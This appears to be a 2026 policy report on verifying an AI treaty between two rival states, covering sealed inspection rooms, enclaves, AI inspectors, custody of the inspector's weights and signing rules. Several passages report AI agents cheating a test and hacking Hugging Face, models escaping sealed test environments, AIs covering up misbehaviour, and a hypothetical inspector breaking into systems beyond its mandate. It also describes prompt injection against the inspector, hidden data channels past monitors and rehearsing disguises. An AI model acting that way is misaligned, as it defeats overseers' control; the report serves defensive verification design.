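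A could check the wiping by filling the memory of B's computer with random data and then asking for random pieces of it. If the computer had kept A's secrets, it would not have room for all the random data unless it had hidden spare capacity. Cankaya describes this test for the host's own servers and estimates that it would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives.

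To let the other computers repeat its model's work exactly, A has to record five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips divided the work, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. With this record, software on an ordinary processor can imitate how the AI chip rounded numbers. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, though his software is not yet built for speed.

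### Glass instead of shared chips

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to building a processor that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear engineers have spent decades on that problem. Even a perfect processor would not be enough, because converting the light in a fibre into bits requires another sophisticated chip. Securing the supply chain for such chips takes years even when only one country's agencies have to trust them.

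Optical parts are much easier to examine. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which engineers from both sides can check under a microscope. The one-way link has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. If a microscope isn't enough, either side can remove a part at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

B's computer could still hide a message in the colour or timing of its light. A's equipment therefore receives each outgoing message and resends it as fresh light, on a schedule that hides the original timing. Another splitter returns a copy of the resent message to B's computer, which compares it with the original to check that A has not changed it.

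A computer simple enough to secure is too slow to run a large AI model. Cankaya would pair it with a fast AI chip that nobody has to trust. The simple computer gives the fast chip the input but withholds the output that A claims its model produced, so a doctored chip can match that output only by doing the calculation properly.

This works for repeating A's computation but not for the inspector's verdict, because there is no earlier verdict to compare it with. A doctored chip could return "compliant" every time. B would have to run the inspector on fast chips from several makers and compare the results.

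The closest working precedent that Cankaya found is TrustGuard, a Princeton project that puts a small "sentry" between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and blocks any output that does not match. The researchers tested it in simulation and built a prototype whose circuit description is only 3,543 lines, short enough that engineers could realistically try to prove it correct. But TrustGuard has a single sentry that everyone must trust, which A and B would not accept.

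### The inspector inside the room

A simple program can check whether a model is on an approved list. Deciding whether its output shows a forbidden use takes judgment, and Cankaya leaves open which software should do that. He points to three existing systems:

- Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude. It reads a record of a computer's activity and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the evidence it relied on. In their demonstration, it used readings such as power use and temperature to tell training from ordinary use and to classify a model's size.
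- Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns in customers' conversations and shows staff only summaries. It can reveal coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not connect it to automatic enforcement.
- Agentic Witnessing uses an AI auditor that reads private files and can answer only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error".

Agentic Witnessing is the closest of these to what A and B need. It runs in a secure enclave, but Cankaya thinks its software could also run in his sealed room. The paper warns about prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to an AI in the material it reads. This is a serious danger for A and B, because A writes the logs that the inspector reads. An officer could add a note saying that a joint commission had already cleared the order, and the inspector might accept it.

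Comparing the computers' results would not catch this trick if they all ran the same inspector. If each side ran its own inspector, the trick would have to fool every one of them, but disagreements that involved no trick would also block results. If B sampled 1,000 items a day and the inspectors disagreed on 2 per cent, the room would withhold 20 results a day, each requiring an investigation.

Cankaya asks only for an inspector with a good enough chance of catching violations and few false alarms. He lists resistance to manipulation as an open problem, and asks whether progress in AI will help the inspectors as well as the systems they inspect. The three examples do not settle this for A and B, since none involved a military host trying to deceive the inspector.

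### How much could get past the taps

Cankaya's design is meant to deter an opponent who wants to cheat in secret. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the gain. If A would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it would gain by cheating, any detection chance above 10 per cent would deter it. This reasoning is less reliable for strike orders than for training runs, because a government that has decided to start a war may no longer care about a bad verdict. Cankaya also concedes that an attacker could practise in secret on a replica of the equipment.

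B's random checks could miss a rare breach, as could the human inspectors' samples of company files. Cankaya gives the example of a data centre with 200,000 AI chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. By the rule of three, about 11,000 checks without a failure would show that fewer than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules, but almost 4.8 million requests could still have broken them. A command centre produces far fewer orders, so A and B could probably check all of them, but A would then have to bring every order into the sealed room.

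A might also run a secret program on the monitored servers and smuggle its results past the tap. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that overwrites the parts of each data packet where A could hide a message with random numbers that both sides generate together. The gateway also releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

The biggest remaining leak is through the model's answers. If checkers have to tolerate small rounding differences, A can hide about 0.1 bits in each word fragment. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 fragments a second, this comes to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the computation exactly would remove most of this leak.

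Data could also leak through radio, sound and power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically keep these leaks below thousands of bits a second, but not stop them entirely. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But 37 bits are enough to identify a ten-metre square in a country the size of the United States, so the same leak could carry 27 target locations every second. The limit would be strict enough for a treaty on training large models, but far too loose for A and B's treaty on strike orders.

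The sealed room needs tighter protection because B's programmable computers handle A's secrets there. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might hold as few as three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. Isolating the command centre's servers would be harder, because B's sensors would have to watch them for suspicious radio signals while the centre uses radio to reach its forces.

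### What the design leaves out

None of this equipment can reveal a site that A never declared. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computers from their work. If A ran a second command centre in secret, it could be breaking the treaty even if every verdict about the first were correct. B would need satellites, spies or chip records to find the second one.

Cankaya also leaves out how the two sides would install the equipment securely and what they would do after a disagreement. A failed match could mean that A cheated, that the software had a bug or that a cosmic ray flipped a bit. Detection will not deter A if it can always blame a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for common false alarms and agree on an investigation that determines whether the cause was error or malice, but he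 has not written the procedure. That procedure may be harder to agree on than the hardware, because investigators would probably have to see the data that the room was built to hide.

### The case for and against secure enclaves

A and B could avoid much of this equipment by running the inspector in a secure enclave (or trusted execution environment, TEE), which would sign a statement identifying the program it was running. According to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves in private AI services, so companies have a commercial reason to fix flaws in enclaves.

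The signed statement is only as reliable as the secret key used to sign it. A few companies, such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, put the keys into their chips and certify them. Anyone who obtained a key, or could get a false one certified, could sign a statement about a program that never ran. All three companies are American, so China would have to trust that the US government would never ask them to help forge a statement. Gloria Z thinks relying only on chip makers from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty.

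Physical attacks are an even more immediate problem. Engineers designed enclaves mainly to keep out hostile software, including software that the machine's owner runs. Someone who can reach the hardware can attach a device to the wires between the processor and its memory, then use predictable patterns in the encrypted data to recover keys. Gloria Z calls this "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state in a treaty dispute. State A would own the building that housed the machine, and if it stole a key, it could sign a verdict of "compliant" without running the inspector.

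Some attacks don't require opening the machine. In one, attackers changed a processor's voltage to cause calculation errors that exposed its keys. Manufacturers can fix such flaws, but A would need only one that they had not found. Guards from both states could make physical attacks harder but could not check how the manufacturer had handled the keys.

Even a genuine signature can be misleading, because it may not cover every setting that affects the program. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's system. For A and B, a setting the signature doesn't cover might change how the inspector reads logs without invalidating the signature.

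An enclave also provides no evidence about what else the machine is running. A could run an approved program in one enclave and a forbidden one in another. Gloria Z estimates that if a data centre with 10,000 chips hid 1 per cent of its computing this way, it could complete a training run above one proposed treaty limit in about 100 days. Taps on the cables should help, because they record traffic from every program that communicates with the outside.

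Gloria Z thinks the main problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. Some security chips now have open designs, and a few are in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But an open design does not show what happened in the factory, so B would still have to trust the manufacturer.

### The Trusted Model Environment

Researchers have built and measured an enclave system, whereas Cankaya's sealed room is still a design. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports tests in which language models with 7 to 9 billion weights ran on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. The enclave stopped the server's owner from reading the data, but a model could still reveal secrets in its answers. The researchers therefore trained the models to resist hostile questions. They also had another AI check every answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret.

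They tested three tasks on three models. The table gives the range across the models. The accuracy score measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Answers leaking secrets under attack, before defences | After defences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer questions about a private document | 59–100% | 1–3% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 |
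| Find categories that several private collections share | 49–100% | 2–4% | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Answer questions from a private database | 80–100% | 0–3% | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 |

The defences worked well, but a leakage rate of a few per cent is still high when a rival state is asking the questions. At 3 per cent, 200 hostile questions would produce about six answers that revealed a secret. This is another reason to restrict the inspector to a few fixed verdicts.

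The true leakage was probably higher. The researchers counted only secrets that an automatic tool had marked, such as names, places and dates, and they call their figures a lower bound. The tool would not have marked a secret such as how fast A's officers react. The researchers also used the same type of model, Qwen3-8B, to check answers for disguised leaks and to score how many remained. If the model missed a leak while checking, it could easily miss it again while scoring. A separate search for the secrets' exact words also found low rates, but it could not detect paraphrases.

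A and B could tolerate the added running time. The model took two to three seconds to answer a question about a document. Checking the answer took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it, when necessary, took a further 29. Producing the signed evidence took about a minute at the start, to fingerprint the model, and then added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time.

For the database task, the model read every record for every question, to hide which records mattered from anyone watching the memory. This cut an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63 to 5 per cent. A and B could likewise have the inspector read all of A's logs, because opening only some files might show A what it was looking for. But the time needed grows with the number of records, and the researchers consider their method too slow for more than 100,000.

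The tests do not resolve the objections to enclaves, because the researchers assumed that everyone trusted the chip maker and left out attacks that infer secrets from signs such as a chip's timing or power use. But their defences against revealing answers are software, so A and B could also use them in Cankaya's sealed room.

### Hardware pilots

Companies have begun to build parts of these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in 2026 by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses a method that can check which model produced an answer even when rounding prevents an exact match.

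The other project belongs to Lucid Computing, a start-up that runs a test site with Nvidia H100 servers. A government-funded red team, a group that tries to break a system to find its weaknesses, has authority over the test plan there. Amodo reports that the team publishes its results, including failures, but Amodo gives no figures from either project and mentions no test of an AI inspector's judgment.

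The published results cover individual parts. Cankaya cites a device from Rice University that removes hidden messages from network traffic at high speed. Its builders used a reprogrammed network switch. He thinks a treaty would probably need purpose-built circuits, which nobody has yet made for this job. He also cites Amodo's comparison of taps and its first memory-wiping experiments, which he describes as early work.

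Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software, where it handled about 39 million bits a second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for the links they have in mind. They expect dedicated hardware to reach the required speed, and think a small team could build a demonstration device within a few months. Such a device could show whether the fingerprinting keeps up with real traffic, but A and B would also need to know whether it survives a determined attack. Lucid's practice of giving the red team control of the tests seems a good model for this, although neither state would likely accept a red team that the other had chosen and paid for.

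## What AI inspectors and outside evaluators have done in practice

The closest thing to a working AI inspector is software that helps the IAEA monitor nuclear fuel. The IAEA had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites in 2021, and its inspectors check the footage for activity that a country has not declared. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) describes this work as a heavy burden at complex sites with many cameras. The software now does part of the searching. It flags images that may matter, such as one of a cask of spent fuel leaving a cooling pond, and an inspector decides what they show. The IAEA says this is already saving resources.

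The agency has not let the software decide by itself. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) named accuracy and false alarms as problems in both reviewing footage and checking spent fuel. In the spent fuel checks, AI sometimes matched traditional instruments but was not good enough to work autonomously.

The IAEA can clear false alarms quickly because its inspectors are allowed to look at the pictures. Suppose each of 1,300 cameras takes a picture every five minutes and the software wrongly flags one picture in a thousand. That makes about 374 false alarms a day, which one person could clear in about an hour at ten seconds each. State B is not allowed to look at State A's logs, so a false alarm from their joint inspector would become an accusation against State A that State B could not check.

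The IAEA can also find training data more easily. Casks move during a plant's ordinary work, so the cameras record plenty of examples, although someone still has to label them and every site looks different. For spent fuel, Sokolov notes that developers can use simulations, since they can calculate from physics what a detector should measure. Developers have no such equations for simulating a careless officer's log.

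### Counting bombers from space

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and opposes intrusive inspections. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton, would use satellites instead, with each country helping the other observe its forces. For bombers, radar satellites would watch air bases through cloud and darkness, and an AI algorithm would find the aircraft, classify them and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would point a sharper optical satellite at the base to read a code painted on each bomber. Human inspectors would compare the codes with the declarations of the country being inspected.

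The painted codes avoid a problem with training data. American B-52s that can carry nuclear weapons have a fin about 30 centimetres long on each side of the fuselage that other B-52s lack. The fin is only about one pixel long in good commercial satellite images, so even thousands of labelled images would give the software almost nothing to learn from. Military satellites take sharper pictures, but governments guard those pictures closely. Pictures of genuine bombers would also not teach the software to recognise an unfamiliar decoy.

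A and B could copy this approach of making the host's activity easier to read. The treaty could require A's command software to record every approval in a fixed format, including the officer's identity, the time and what was on the screen. The inspector would then need fewer training examples. A could falsify these records, just as it could paint a false code on a bomber. Morić and Korda expect inconsistencies to expose large-scale cheating over time. That seems right for a fleet of bombers, but it would be little help against a single unapproved order.

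Satellites also have hours to detect some missile work. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, with cranes and support vehicles in plain view. Mobile launchers were harder to catch, even for inspectors on the ground. New START gave the host an hour before it had to lock down a base for inspection, and American inspectors found that Russia often had time to move its launchers out. A would need less than an hour to replace a model.

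### Tests that reached real systems

The IAEA's software and the proposed bomber counter only observe. In 2026, AI systems that could also act broke into real organisations during tests, which their developers had not intended. In July, agents at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, then entered outside organisations' systems.

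Testers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, then let them resume after strengthening its test systems and imposing new rules on the outside organisations. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

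An inspector that can act might exceed its mandate in the same way. Suppose the joint inspector can open files and run programs in A's command centre, and has to establish whether an officer approved each order. One log is missing, so the inspector breaks into a neighbouring system to look for a copy. A's guards would see a machine that B helped to build attacking a military network, perhaps during a crisis, and could not tell whether B had planned it. If A reported a break-in but refused to show the evidence, B might suspect that A had invented the break-in to end the inspection.

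The safest inspector would read only what A delivered to it, as in Cankaya's sealed room, but it could not search for a log that A had left out. A and B could let it choose from a short list of requests, such as the previous hour's log, and record any refusal. They would also need a way to stop it quickly. The inspector should have no access to the equipment that records its actions, because METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour (METR, 2026).

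### AI agents as investigators

AI also did something close to an inspector's job after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit went to OpenAI to find out what its agents had done. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

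This is more worrying for A and B than a poor test score, because the investigators were using AI on a real case and wanted it to succeed. They could at least read the original records when an agent's account looked doubtful, but B's officers could not do this with A's logs. An overconfident inspector would also return "compliant" or "not compliant" when it should return "no finding", and B could not tell this from the verdict.

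Good results on practice cases would give only limited reassurance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less dependable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. A command centre in which models, officers and drones affect one another would be among the hardest cases.

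### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work within the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

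*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express, reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. The companies also worried that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Proposed safeguards included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

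Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the arrangement is the highest of three tiers and that evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI announced four pilots a month later, and the one with Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of those terms.

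| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and limits on which staff the team can question freely |
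| Publication | No company veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other pilots are narrower still. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

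Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The same rule would suit A and B when the inspector's verdict depends on an officer's explanation. A would have to confirm the explanation or refuse to by a fixed time, and B would learn only whether A had confirmed or refused.

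Officers may be afraid to explain anything, though. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was for how they communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An officer who told a rival's inspector about an unapproved strike order could face much worse than dismissal.

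### The first results

The most substantial result so far comes from a METR study of Anthropic that began before the September promise and is separate from it. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, using data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times.

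Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

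The published study therefore resembles an inspector's verdict, since it gives a conclusion while much of the evidence stays secret. It is still useful to anyone who trusts METR's judgment. METR also listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know which parts of the argument they must take on trust. A and B could attach a similar list to each verdict, using wording they agreed on beforehand.

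Access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a visit of only three weeks, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

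Evaluators can also become too accommodating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR depends on good relations with the companies, and that this gave it a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. An AI inspector that needs no future invitation would be less exposed to this pressure, although the people who maintain it would still need A to let them in.

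### Why a rival state would get less

Even METR is not routinely shown the architecture of Anthropic's models, which B would consider essential. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that this is because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic also chose METR as its own evaluator, and the METR team works apart even from colleagues who have other projects with the company. B would be asking to put a machine with full access to a military model inside a facility that B might one day have to attack.

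The law also protects both sides in the American arrangements. Anthropic could sue an evaluator who sold its secrets, and the government could investigate a company that hid a danger. The Federal Trade Commission has already opened an inquiry into AI laboratories. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, although the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory. But none of these powers would help B if A refused to open a command centre, or help A if B stole its secrets. Each could only appeal to the other, punish it or leave the treaty.

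A and B would have an advantage over METR because each would inspect the other. If A reduced B's access, B could reduce A's by the same amount. METR has nothing comparable to withhold from OpenAI, whose promise of "employee-like access" became a set of limited pilots within about two months. The threat of retaliation should make both states more careful about breaking their promises, but it could also turn a dispute over one missing log into the closure of every site in both countries.

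Rivals will also ask what else an inspection proposal is meant to achieve. Amodei's essay called for slower development and outside evaluators, but also for measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety. If A proposed a joint inspector while trying to deny B the chips to run it, B would have good reason to suspect that the inspector was another way for A to stay ahead.

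## Who holds the inspector's weights, approves its updates and can shut it down

METR examines models that belong to someone else. A jointly built inspector has no single owner, so States A and B have to decide who keeps its weights, who may change them and who can turn it off. Deciding who keeps the weights is the hardest part, because a state that cannot examine them has little reason to trust the inspector, but a state with its own copy can test and adjust its systems in private until they pass.

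Suppose the inspector catches 95 per cent of disguised violations. A invents 100 disguises for an unapproved strike order and tries them all on its copy of the inspector. About five get through, and A uses only those. The inspector still scores 95 per cent in joint tests, but it catches none of the disguises A uses. Without a copy, A would have to try its disguises in real inspections, and the inspector would catch A 19 times on average before one worked.

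Secure enclaves do not remove this conflict. Shumailov and colleagues note that the parties can fully verify what an enclave is running only if they share the model and all the software used to deploy it. Sharing the model also makes rehearsal possible.

A also has reason to keep the weights from B because they may retain pieces of A's real command logs, if the training included them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) cites researchers who extracted training data from deployed models. If B stole some of A's logs, it could also use its copy of the inspector to interpret them, since the inspector is good at reading A's logs.

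### Four ways to hold the weights

| Arrangement | Who can examine the weights | Who can rehearse in private | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each state has a full copy | Both | Both | Each can search for disguises that pass |
| Each state has half of every weight | Neither alone | Neither alone | The halves have to come together before the model can run |
| One sealed copy | Neither | Neither | A planted flaw is harder to find |
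| The states finish the inspector after committing their systems | Both, once it is finished | Both, but only on similar models | Some disguises will work on the whole family |

Giving A and B each a full copy of the weights is the fairest arrangement and the easiest to run, but because both are hosts, it also gives them an equal opportunity to cheat.

Splitting the weights takes simple arithmetic. Suppose one weight is 37. A machine picks a random number, 85, and gives it to state A. It adds 85 to the weight and gives state B the last two digits of the total, 22. Neither state can work out the weight alone, because A's number is random and B's could have come from any weight between 0 and 99. Together, they can recover 37 by subtracting 85 from 22 and adding 100.

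The states could join the halves inside the sealed room for each inspection and wipe the room's computers afterwards. They could also use multi-party computation to run the model without joining the halves, but Bicakci rules this out for the near term because the communication it needs grows too fast as the model gets larger. Another problem with splitting the model is that each state already has all of it if both have repeated the training to check it.

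A sealed copy would work much like the system Bicakci designed for public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. Applicants never see the model or its scoring rules, so they cannot tailor their proposals to them. The agency publishes a signed manifest, a list of fingerprints of the approved model, rules and instructions. An auditor can check that an enclave used the approved versions on the original application. Applicants might still work out some of the rules from who gets funded.

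Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the manifest, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest. A and B could jointly sign the manifest for their inspector. But a sealed inspector would be unfamiliar to both states, while the grant agency knows its own model. B could send a scanning program into the sealed room to look for backdoors, but A would let very little of the result out.

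The remaining option is to finish training the inspector only after A has committed to its models and logs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests a similar order for records, with the host committing to them before the ones to be checked are chosen. Each month, after A's commitment, A and B could draw a random seed and run the last stage of training, so A could not have rehearsed against that exact inspector.

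A could still train practice versions with other seeds. If a disguise that fooled them had an independent 60 per cent chance of fooling each new inspector, it would get through all 12 monthly inspections only 0.2 per cent of the time. But a disguise that exploited a mistake common to all versions would get through every time. Each new inspector would also have to pass the agreed test cases before use.

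A combination is probably better than any one of these. Harack and colleagues want the infrastructure to be as open as possible, while each state keeps some test content to itself. A and B could build most of the inspector openly, then add a short final stage of training in the sealed room, using secret cases from both sides. When they retired that version, both states would get full access to its weights and the secret cases. A saboteur would know that the other side would eventually be able to examine all of this. But the host could practise on each retired inspector, so the states would need to change the secret cases substantially each time.

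### Two keys or three

Whatever the states decide about the weights, they can require both sides to sign any new version before it runs. According to Cankaya, checking for both signatures is simple enough for a small, secure processor, even if the software being signed is complex. Each state could make its own processor to run this check.

The simplest rule is two-of-two, under which nothing happens unless A and B both sign. Britain and the United States used a rule like this for 60 American Thor nuclear missiles kept in eastern England between 1958 and 1963. A British key started the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The Americans could have kept tighter control by storing all the warheads at one base, but making the missiles ready would then have taken up to 57 hours, compared with 15 minutes when both keys were at the launch sites.

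Besides the keys, the two governments agreed in 1958 on how to consult each other before using the weapons, and later leaders updated and reaffirmed that agreement, according to the historical study *A matter of joint decision*. Their experience shows that dual control can work mechanically, but because they were close allies with a common enemy, it doesn't show that rivals would accept it.

In 1962 the United States said it would stop supporting the Thor missiles after October 1964, and Britain decided to retire them. The partnership ended without either country refusing to turn its key. A state that supplied the inspector's chips or spare parts would have a similar veto, whatever the signing rules were.

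A two-of-three rule adds a neutral party and lets any two of the three approve an update. Threshold signatures make this possible with a single key that nobody holds in full. Suppose the secret key is 10. The states draw a line that starts at a height of 10 and rises by 4 at each step, and they give each party one point on it:

- A gets 14, the height at step 1.
- B gets 18, the height at step 2.
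- The neutral party gets 22, the height at step 3.

Any two parties can work out the slope and follow the line back to 10, but one party alone cannot, because lines with every possible starting height pass through its point. Real schemes use very large numbers and let two parties produce a signature without putting the key together.

| Event | Two-of-two | Two-of-three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refuses to sign | No update | B and the neutral party can approve it |
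| The neutral party secretly works for A | No effect | A can approve any version it likes |
| A loses its key | No updates until the states agree on a new key | B and the neutral party can still sign |
| The neutral party withdraws | No effect | A and B must both sign everything |
| A leaves the treaty | No updates | B and the neutral party can still sign, but A can lock the door |

The neutral party's key would be a very attractive target for theft. If A had a 1 per cent chance each year of secretly getting hold of it, the chance over ten years would be almost 10 per cent. Under two-of-two, A would have to steal B's key, which B has a strong reason to guard.

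A and B could use both rules. Installing a new version, which might contain a backdoor, would require both states' signatures. Returning to a version that both had already approved would require only two of the three parties' signatures. The neutral party could then help break a deadlock but could never help one state install a version the other had never approved.

To replace a party that leaves, the remaining parties could draw a new line that still starts at 10 but rises by 7, which gives points of 17, 24 and 31. An old point would no longer work with a new one. A's old 14 and B's new 24, for instance, lead back to 4 instead of 10. But two old points still lead to 10, so anyone who had kept one could combine it with the departed party's point to recover the key. It is safer to create a new key and make every inspection machine reject the old one.

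The internet system that turns website names into numerical addresses is a long-running example of shared control over a key. The system relies on a single root key for authentication. ICANN, the organisation that manages the key, keeps it in secure devices at two sites in the United States. Volunteers from around the world help guard the devices. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three normally have to take part before anyone can use the key. They follow a published script while the public watches online.

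These ceremonies have taken place since 2010, but small problems have caused delays. ICANN postponed one in February 2020 because a safe would not open. It also put off its first replacement of the root key by a year, to October 2018, after finding signs that some networks were not ready. A and B should expect similar trouble and sign routine approvals well before they need them. They also face a risk that ICANN does not, because the internet's volunteers all want the signature to happen, while a government that wanted to avoid an inspection could gain a lot from a delay.

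### One update from start to finish

Suppose B's engineers discover that the inspector ignores time zones. In one case, a strike order went out at 14:07 and the log shows an approval at 14:02. But the officer's clock was set to a time zone an hour behind, so he approved the order 55 minutes after it was sent. The engineers propose 2,000 new training examples to correct the mistake.

Officers from both states read all the examples. At ten minutes per example, this takes one person on each side about 333 hours, or two months. Both states then repeat the training and confirm that they get the same weights. If the final stage is sealed, they can do this only for the open part.

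The new version has to pass the old tests as well as the new ones, because training that corrects one mistake can cause another. The states would therefore have to rerun all 600 or so agreed cases.

Each state should also run the old and new versions on its own past logs. If the verdicts differ on 60 of 10,000 logs, A's officers can read all 60. If the update was meant to fix time-zone errors, most of the 60 should involve time zones. If half of them don't, the update changes more than its developers said it would, and A should refuse to sign it. A can tell B how many verdicts changed without showing B the logs.

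The signatures have to cover the inspector's instructions, its list of verdicts and the surrounding software as well as its weights. They should also cover a version number, because otherwise A could reinstall the old inspector, which still has valid signatures and still ignores time zones. A machine that the states wipe after every inspection keeps no record of which version is the latest, so B should name the version in its signed request for an inspection.

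Cankaya leaves open how the states would get new software into the sealed room securely. Some device has to send it, and both states must be able to trust what that device sends. People from both states could watch the transfer, and each state's computer in the room could check the file's fingerprint before loading it.

Then the states have to show that the old version is gone. They can test the machine's memory with random data, as A would do to check that B's computer had forgotten its secrets. They also need to time the answers, because a machine rigged to cheat could fetch missing data from elsewhere. The machine's own working memory replies in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while Cankaya estimates that fetching data from a neighbouring computer takes one to two microseconds. He knows of no demonstration that the two can be told apart over a network, so it would be safer to disconnect the machine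 during the test.

This test covers only the machine in front of the inspectors. A model with 8 billion one-byte weights fits on a memory card, so no test can show that nobody kept a copy. The states can only make sure that an old version's verdicts no longer count.

### When one side refuses to sign

Two months of reading is too long for an urgent fix. Suppose B finds that a certain phrase in a log makes the inspector answer "compliant". Explaining the problem would tell A how to cheat, but without an explanation, A would be asked to approve a hurried change to a machine that will read its secrets. If A refuses, B cannot tell whether A suspects a trap or has been using the phrase for months.

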